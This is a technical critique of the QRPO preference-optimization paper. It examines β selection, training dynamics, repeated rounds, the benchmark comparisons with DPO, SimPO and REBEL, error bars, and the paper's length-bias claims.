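With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, n must reach about e¹⁰⁰ before the error falls to 1. The paper rounds this to 10⁴⁰, but e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 10⁴³.

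The derivation is sound, but it assumes rewards with a standard deviation of ten times β. The optimal policy's answers would then score, on average, ten standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. Its KL divergence from π_ref would be 50 nats, compared with 1.3 for the quantile reward at the same β. The sample size is enormous mostly because no fine-tuning run could reach such a policy.

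A fairer comparison puts both methods' optimal policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and the two methods are then about equally noisy. For normal rewards, a divergence of 1.3 nats corresponds to σ ≈ 1.6β. With n = 200, the formula then gives an error of about 0.25 nats in log Z. The quantile method's error in the target log-ratio is 0.21 nats for an answer at quantile 0.9 and 0.35 nats for one at the median.

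So most of the reduction in noise comes from replacing the reward with one that requires only a modest change in the model, and less of it comes from knowing Z exactly. The known constant still has practical advantages. Reward spreads differ between prompts, so a β that suits one prompt's raw rewards may be far too small for another's, whereas quantiles put every prompt on the same scale. The logarithm of an estimated Z is also too low on average, so training would raise the probability of too many answers, while errors in the quantile average out. These are good reasons to use QRPO with continuous rewards, but estimating Z directly is still possible.

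### Choosing β when probabilities fall

In a QRPO run, the target can require the preferred answers to become less likely, a change that people who train with DPO often take as a bad sign.

When the training answers come from π_ref, their average log-ratio must fall during training, because its expected value under π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever π differs from π_ref. At the exact optimum for β = 0.1, this value is −2.7 nats. Matrenok and colleagues saw the log-ratio fall in their off-policy runs at every β from 0.0001 to 0.1. The fall alone is not evidence that training is going well or badly.

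In the offline preference data, the average quantile was 0.91 for chosen answers and 0.45 for rejected ones. The outcome of training on this data depends on β. At β = 0.1, the average starting errors are +0.14 for chosen answers and −0.32 for rejected ones. In the training curves, the chosen answers first became less likely, then rose above their starting probability. The authors attribute the dip to the stronger push on rejected answers, which also makes similar chosen answers less likely until the model learns to tell them apart. A brief dip at this β is therefore not a reason to stop a run.

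The best chat models came from much smaller values, down to 0.0003. With one reference answer, the targets then become extremely lopsided:

| β | Starting error, answer wins | Starting error, answer loses | Target log-ratio, wins | Target log-ratio, loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.230 | −0.770 | +2.3 | −7.7 |
| 0.01 | +0.046 | −0.954 | +4.6 | −95 |
| 0.001 | +0.0069 | −0.9931 | +6.9 | −993 |
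| 0.0003 | +0.0024 | −0.9976 | +8.1 | −3,325 |

At β = 0.0003, a losing answer pushes about 400 times as hard as a winning one, so training consists almost entirely of making losing answers less likely. Even if 91% of chosen answers beat their reference answer, the other 9% supply about 98% of the total push on chosen answers, so the net effect is to make chosen answers less likely.

The last column also shows targets that the model cannot usefully fit. For a 300-token answer, a log-ratio of −3,325 means lowering each token's log-probability by 11 nats on average, and the model would stop writing sensible text long before that. At β = 0.1, training stops pushing a losing answer down once its log-ratio reaches −7.7, but at β = 0.0003 a fall of 100 nats reduces the error by only 3%. QRPO therefore gives each answer a reachable stopping point when β is large, but not in the range that produced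 the best chat scores.

Training mostly lowers the probability of answers in the data, so other answers must gain probability. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the model still improves because it generalizes from bad answers losing more probability than good ones, which makes answers even better than those in the data more likely. They also warn that nothing in the loss controls where the probability goes. In their runs with small β, the model improved quickly at first and later degraded sharply. They consider a small β unsuitable for large training pipelines, where damage may appear on tasks outside the training data, and recommend a larger one.

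### Spotting a failing run

The training loss is a weak warning sign. At β = 0.0003 and n = 1, almost all of it comes from the losing answers, and their log-ratios would have to fall by about 170 nats to lower it by 10%. A nearly flat loss curve is therefore normal at these settings, whether the model is improving or collapsing.

Matrenok and colleagues instead saved five checkpoints per run, used each one to answer held-out prompts, and scored the answers. They used half of the prompts to choose checkpoints and the other half to report results. This takes more compute than reading a loss curve, but it measures the quality of the model's answers, as far as the reward model can be trusted.

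QRPO often needed early stopping. The paper covers 24 combinations of two starting models, two chat datasets and six ways of preparing the data. For each, it lists the best QRPO checkpoint across nine pairs of β and learning rate. The last checkpoint was the best in only seven combinations, and in five the best was the first one saved, about a fifth of the way through training. DPO also often peaked early, and its last checkpoint was the best in only three combinations.

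In two combinations, no QRPO checkpoint had a higher validation reward than the model it started from. Both used Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback prompts, with training pairs drawn at random from the model's own answers. One started from the original model, with a reward of 0.1335, and the other started after supervised fine-tuning had lowered the reward to 0.1243. Each combination produced 45 checkpoints, five for each of nine pairs of settings, so one badly chosen learning rate cannot explain either failure.

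The form of the data is a partial explanation. A random answer from π_ref beats all three reference answers only a quarter of the time, and at these small values of β, training strongly pushes down the probability of the rest. When the pairs instead contained the best and worst of six answers, the original Mistral model improved to 0.1458. But Llama 8B, trained on random pairs from the same prompts, rose from 0.1278 to 0.1502, so random pairs do not always fail. SimPO also failed to improve the model in one case, Llama with Magpie-Air. A larger β was the obvious remedy to try for QRPO, but the chat comparison included no value above 0.003.

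### Training in repeated rounds

For large pipelines, Matrenok and colleagues recommend several rounds of training at a relatively large β. After each round, the trained model becomes the new π_ref and generates new answers. They cite the Llama 3 models, which Meta trained with several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1. Updating π_ref also solves a problem specific to quantiles. Once a model is much better than π_ref, nearly all its answers get a quantile close to 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from very good ones.

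Older answers can stay in the training set with their raw rewards unchanged, but their quantiles and reference log-probabilities have to be recalculated for the new π_ref.

The paper's rule that N rounds at β equal one round at β/N fails when each round recalculates the quantiles. The model then moves much further from its starting point:

| Training, fitted exactly | Win rate over the original model | KL divergence from it |
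|---|---|---|
| One round, β = 0.1 | 90% | 1.3 |
| One round, β = 0.05 | 95% | 2.0 |
| Two rounds, β = 0.1, new quantiles | 98.9% | 3.5 |
| One round, β = 0.011 | 98.9% | 3.5 |

Two rounds at β = 0.1 thus end up near a single round at β = 0.011. Each round multiplies the probability of a top answer by about 1/β, so N rounds at β act roughly like one round at β^N. Following the paper's rule would therefore let the model move much further from the original than intended. To match one round at 0.05, two rounds would each need a β of roughly 0.2.

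Keeping the original quantiles as a fixed reward would restore the rule, but the known value of Z would no longer apply. Answers from the new reference policy cluster near the top of the old scale, so their quantiles are no longer uniform. The new value can be calculated only if the first round reached its optimum exactly, which real training does not do. The paper's experiments all used a single round, so they do not show how well repeated rounds work.

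## Judging the results against DPO, REBEL and SimPO

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO in 2025, training 225 models with each method. They started from two small models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, that had not gone through this last stage of training. They avoided models that had because developers tune finished models to balance many benchmarks, so a gain on one benchmark may hide losses on others.

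### How the comparison worked

For chat, each method trained both models on prompts from Magpie-Air and from UltraFeedback. The training answers were the dataset's own, the best and worst of six the model generated, or a random two of those six. Each of these three options was tested with and without first fine-tuning the model on the dataset's better answers, which made six settings for each model and dataset. Each setting had nine runs, covering three learning rates and three values of β, for a total of 216 runs per method. Each method also trained Llama on LeetCode problems in another nine runs.

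ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the rewards for QRPO and REBEL and most of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO. With five checkpoints per run, each method had 270 candidate checkpoints for each pairing of model and dataset. The authors chose among them on about 1,000 validation prompts, first by ArmoRM reward and then, among near-ties, by length-corrected reward. They reported scores on separate test prompts so that luck in the selection would not inflate the results, and they note that earlier work on offline alignment had not used such a three-way split into training, validation and test data.

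Each method had the same number of runs, but the tuning was not equal in every respect. In chat, the β values for DPO, REBEL and SimPO came from earlier papers, while those for QRPO came from preliminary experiments on another chat dataset. SimPO's second hyperparameter, the margin γ, stayed at 0.5. In all five comparisons (four in chat and one in code), SimPO's best β was at one end of the range tested, so a wider search might have improved its results.

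### Chat results

AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, served as the external test of chat quality. A language model judge compares each answer with one from a November 2023 preview of GPT-4, now an old model. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also uses a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length. The table gives this length-controlled win rate in percent, with the raw win rate in brackets.

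| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 (10.8) | 18.1 (10.8) | 27.6 (21.6) | 27.2 (21.4) |
| DPO | 47.7 (53.7) | 39.4 (34.3) | 42.1 (49.8) | 38.8 (39.0) |
| SimPO | 49.2 (49.6) | 47.0 (39.2) | 44.0 (49.9) | 38.8 (34.8) |
| REBEL | 46.3 (45.5) | 39.5 (37.8) | 40.7 (46.5) | 31.5 (35.5) |
| QRPO | 50.6 (56.5) | 49.8 (65.6) | 44.4 (46.6) | 38.8 (36.7) |

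After length control, QRPO leads SimPO by 1.4 and 2.8 points on Llama. On Mistral, it is level with the best baselines. The untrained Mistral model is the same in both columns, yet its two scores differ by at least as much as QRPO's 0.4-point lead on Magpie-Air.

The reported standard errors make the Llama leads look more certain than they are. With 805 questions, a raw win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which the paper reports correctly. But for the trained models' length-controlled win rates, it reports errors of only 0.1 to 0.4. To reduce the error from 1.8 to 0.1, the regression would have to explain more than 99% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, which is implausible. If the true error is near 1.8 points, a lead of 1.4 could easily be due to chance, and a lead of 2.8 is uncertain.

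The larger lead also mixes the effects of the method and the data. On UltraFeedback, the selected DPO, SimPO and REBEL versions of Llama were trained on answers Llama had generated. The selected QRPO version was trained on the dataset's answers, after supervised fine-tuning had lowered the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%. QRPO then raised it to 49.8% within 100 training steps. Two other QRPO checkpoints had slightly higher validation rewards, but this one was selected based on length-corrected reward. The paper doesn't report AlpacaEval scores for the other methods when trained on the dataset's answers.

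QRPO does less well on ArmoRM's scores, although the abstract says it "consistently achieves top performance" on measures that include reward model scores. On the original ArmoRM reward, which QRPO was trained to raise, it does not have the highest test score for any of the four pairings of model and dataset. SimPO scores highest on both Llama pairings and DPO on both Mistral pairings. QRPO is within the error bars of the leader in two of the four and clearly behind in the other two. On the length-corrected reward, it is first or within the error bars of first in all four.

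Using the results in the appendix, we can also compare the four methods within each data setting, where they all train on answers from the same source. There are 24 such comparisons, six for each pairing of model and dataset. The table shows how often each method has the highest test reward, although some margins are too small to mean much.

| Method | Highest original reward | Highest length-corrected reward |
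|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13 | 8 |
| DPO | 9 | 5 |
| QRPO | 1 | 7 |
| REBEL | 1 | 4 |

QRPO is competitive for someone who can try all six settings and keep the best result. On Magpie-Air, its best Llama model has a reward of 0.1972, against 0.1976 for SimPO. But for someone whose data are already fixed, SimPO or DPO would more often have given a higher ArmoRM reward. QRPO did especially badly on random pairs of the model's own answers. Its two failed runs were in this setting, where more reference answers might have helped.

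### Code results

An average of 30% on LeetCode means the programs pass 30% of the unit tests, not that the model solves 30% of the problems. The QRPO paper splits the benchmark's 228 test problems into two halves of roughly 114, with the same mix of difficulty. All methods started from a model fine-tuned on correct solutions.

| Method | Tests passed, validation half (%) | Tests passed, test half (%) |
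|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| SimPO | 28.0 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 30.1 | 26.1 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| QRPO | 31.6 | 32.7 |

QRPO beats DPO by 2.5 points on the test half, but they tie on the validation half. The test half is the fairer comparison, because the paper uses validation scores to pick the best checkpoint, which makes them somewhat too high for every method. The test half has only 114 problems, though. Programs often pass nearly all tests or nearly none, so the choice of problems alone can give each score a standard error of up to 4 points. Some of this error cancels when two methods are tested on the same problems, but a lead of 2.5 points is still weak evidence that QRPO is better.

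Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's advantage to its use of the pass rate itself, which loses information when converted to a preference. This experiment is the best suited to showing such an effect, because QRPO had a graded signal from 20 reference answers per problem. However, REBEL also trains on the size of the reward gap between two programs, and it did worse than DPO on both halves, so the size of the reward is not enough to explain the ranking. It may still help when each answer has its own target, as in QRPO, but the experiment does not test this separately.

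### What the error bars leave out

The error bars on ArmoRM rewards and LeetCode scores cover three rounds of sampling from each trained model, not repeated training. Repeating all 900 training runs would have taken too much compute, but the authors could have repeated only the runs behind the 20 selected models, one per method in each of the five comparisons. Training each of these twice more would have added 40 runs.

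The experiments also don't compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO, so they don't show how much quality, if any, QRPO loses by not generating new answers during training. The comparison matters most for code, where unit tests can score new answers automatically.

The comparison also leaves out KTO, because its loss departs from the usual objective and because it had performed worse than DPO and SimPO in the SimPO paper. KTO would still have been a useful control on Magpie-Air, where QRPO's reward was also binary, to show whether the known normalizing constant improves on KTO's approach.

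A limited search turned up neither public reviews of the paper by Matrenok and colleagues nor an independent comparison of QRPO with other methods.

### Length bias and average length

The claim of less length bias rests on plots of the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, against answer length. For each answer that a trained model gives to a test prompt, the authors standardize the length L:

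standardized length = (L − μ_L(x)) / σ_L(x)

Here μ_L(x) and σ_L(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the reference answers to the same prompt. A value of 1 means the answer is one standard deviation longer than the average reference answer. Normalizing by prompt avoids mistaking a long answer for length bias when the prompt calls for an essay.

The main plot covers the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air. For DPO, longer answers tend to have a higher implicit reward. SimPO shows the same upward trend, even though its loss divides by length and its answers are shorter than DPO's on average. The trend is much weaker for QRPO and REBEL. After supervised fine-tuning, all four models trained on the dataset's answers, so a difference in data does not explain the result.

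Matrenok and colleagues argue that a trend in the implicit reward with answer length is a feature of the policy, because the policy is optimal for that reward. But the implicit reward can rise with length even if training has not changed how long the answers are. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token adds a positive amount on average when the trained model wrote the text. Suppose training changes only the choice of words, by 0.02 nats per token. The model's 250-token answers then have an average log-ratio of 5, and its 500-token answers average 10. On answers written by the reference policy, the average log-ratio would be negative and would fall with length.

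The plots therefore don't prove that DPO and SimPO learned to prefer long answers. One would expect some upward trend from any policy that has moved away from the reference. A flat trend could mean that a model changed less per token, that its changes are concentrated in a few tokens, or that training made its long answers relatively less likely. Also plotting the log-ratios of reference answers, or comparing models at the same KL divergence, would help distinguish these explanations.

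A weak trend between implicit reward and length also doesn't show how long the answers are on average. QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback has a raw win rate of 65.6%, which falls to 49.8% after length control. This 15.8-point gap is about twice the next largest in the table and suggests that the model writes long answers. There is little sign of a matching jump in quality, since the model's original ArmoRM reward is only 0.0013 above DPO's, while their raw win rates differ by 31 points. Users who pay per token would care about long answers whether or not the implicit reward rises with length.

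The length-corrected ArmoRM reward complicates the picture further. Matrenok and colleagues introduced it because ArmoRM, although its training included a correction for verbosity, still showed some length bias on answers unlike those in UltraFeedback. For each trained model, they fit a line to reward against length, with both standardized per prompt, and use its slope k:

corrected reward = R − k × standardized length × σ_R(x)

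where σ_R(x) is the standard deviation of the reference rewards for the prompt. If a model writes long answers and the longer ones score higher, the correction lowers its reward. If the longer ones score lower, k is negative and the correction raises it.

The second case seems to apply to QRPO. On Llama with Magpie-Air, the correction raises its reward from 0.1972 to 0.2005, and its AlpacaEval scores suggest that its answers are fairly long. In another data setting, the correction raises a QRPO model's reward from 0.1790 to 0.1994, a larger increase than the model's 0.0141 gain over its starting point. The correction is fair if ArmoRM lowers scores merely because answers are long. But if the answers are long because they are rambling or repetitive, the low scores are deserved, and the correction credits the model for answers it did not write.

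For the same four models as in the main plot, the correction lowers REBEL's reward by 0.0048 and DPO's by 0.0039, and leaves SimPO's almost unchanged. This ordering is quite different from the one in the plot, where REBEL looks much less biased than DPO and SimPO. The plot shows whether a policy raised the probability of its longer answers more than that of its shorter ones, while the correction measures how much of the policy's average reward is associated with length. Neither is enough by itself to call a method free of length bias.

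### Do preference labels bring length bias back?

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that QRPO and REBEL benefit from ArmoRM's length correction because they train on its scores, and that DPO and SimPO lose the correction when the scores become preferences. On their project page, they present the conjecture as a finding.

Turning scores into labels does not always cause length bias. If ArmoRM's score is independent of length for a given prompt, the longer of two random answers wins half the time, so the labels are unbiased too. But the labels can favor longer answers even when the scores do not on average. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of pairs by 0.01 and loses the other 20% by 0.04. The average gap is zero, so fitting the gaps gives length no overall advantage, but training only on which answer won still favors longer answers.

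REBEL fits this explanation because it trains on the size of the gap. QRPO in the main plot doesn't fit it, because with one reference answer per prompt, its binary reward discarded the size of the gap, as a preference label does. In the example above, a longer training answer would get a reward of 1 in 80% of cases, so QRPO should pick up the same bias as DPO.

The form of the loss matches the results better. DPO and SimPO use a logistic loss, which keeps widening the gap between the likelihoods of two answers, while REBEL and QRPO use a squared loss to fit fixed targets.

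| Loss | Trained on who won | Trained on the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO, SimPO: upward trend | not tested |
| Squared | QRPO with one reference answer: little trend | REBEL: little trend |

This is only suggestive, because the methods also differ in β and in whether they use pairs. A direct test would retrain REBEL with each reward gap replaced by its sign multiplied by the average gap size. If the upward trend appeared, information lost in the labels would be the likely cause, but if REBEL stayed flat, that would count against the conjecture.

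Filling the empty cell in the table would mean making the opposite change and training DPO on probabilities that reflect the size of the reward gap instead of on all-or-nothing labels. ArmoRM's scores differ by only hundredths, so every probability would be close to 50% unless the gaps were rescaled first. Both tests would need several training runs per method and models at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy. A third test would be to train QRPO on the same data with 1, 3 and 20 reference answers. If the conjecture is right, length bias should shrink as more reference answers make the quantile finer.
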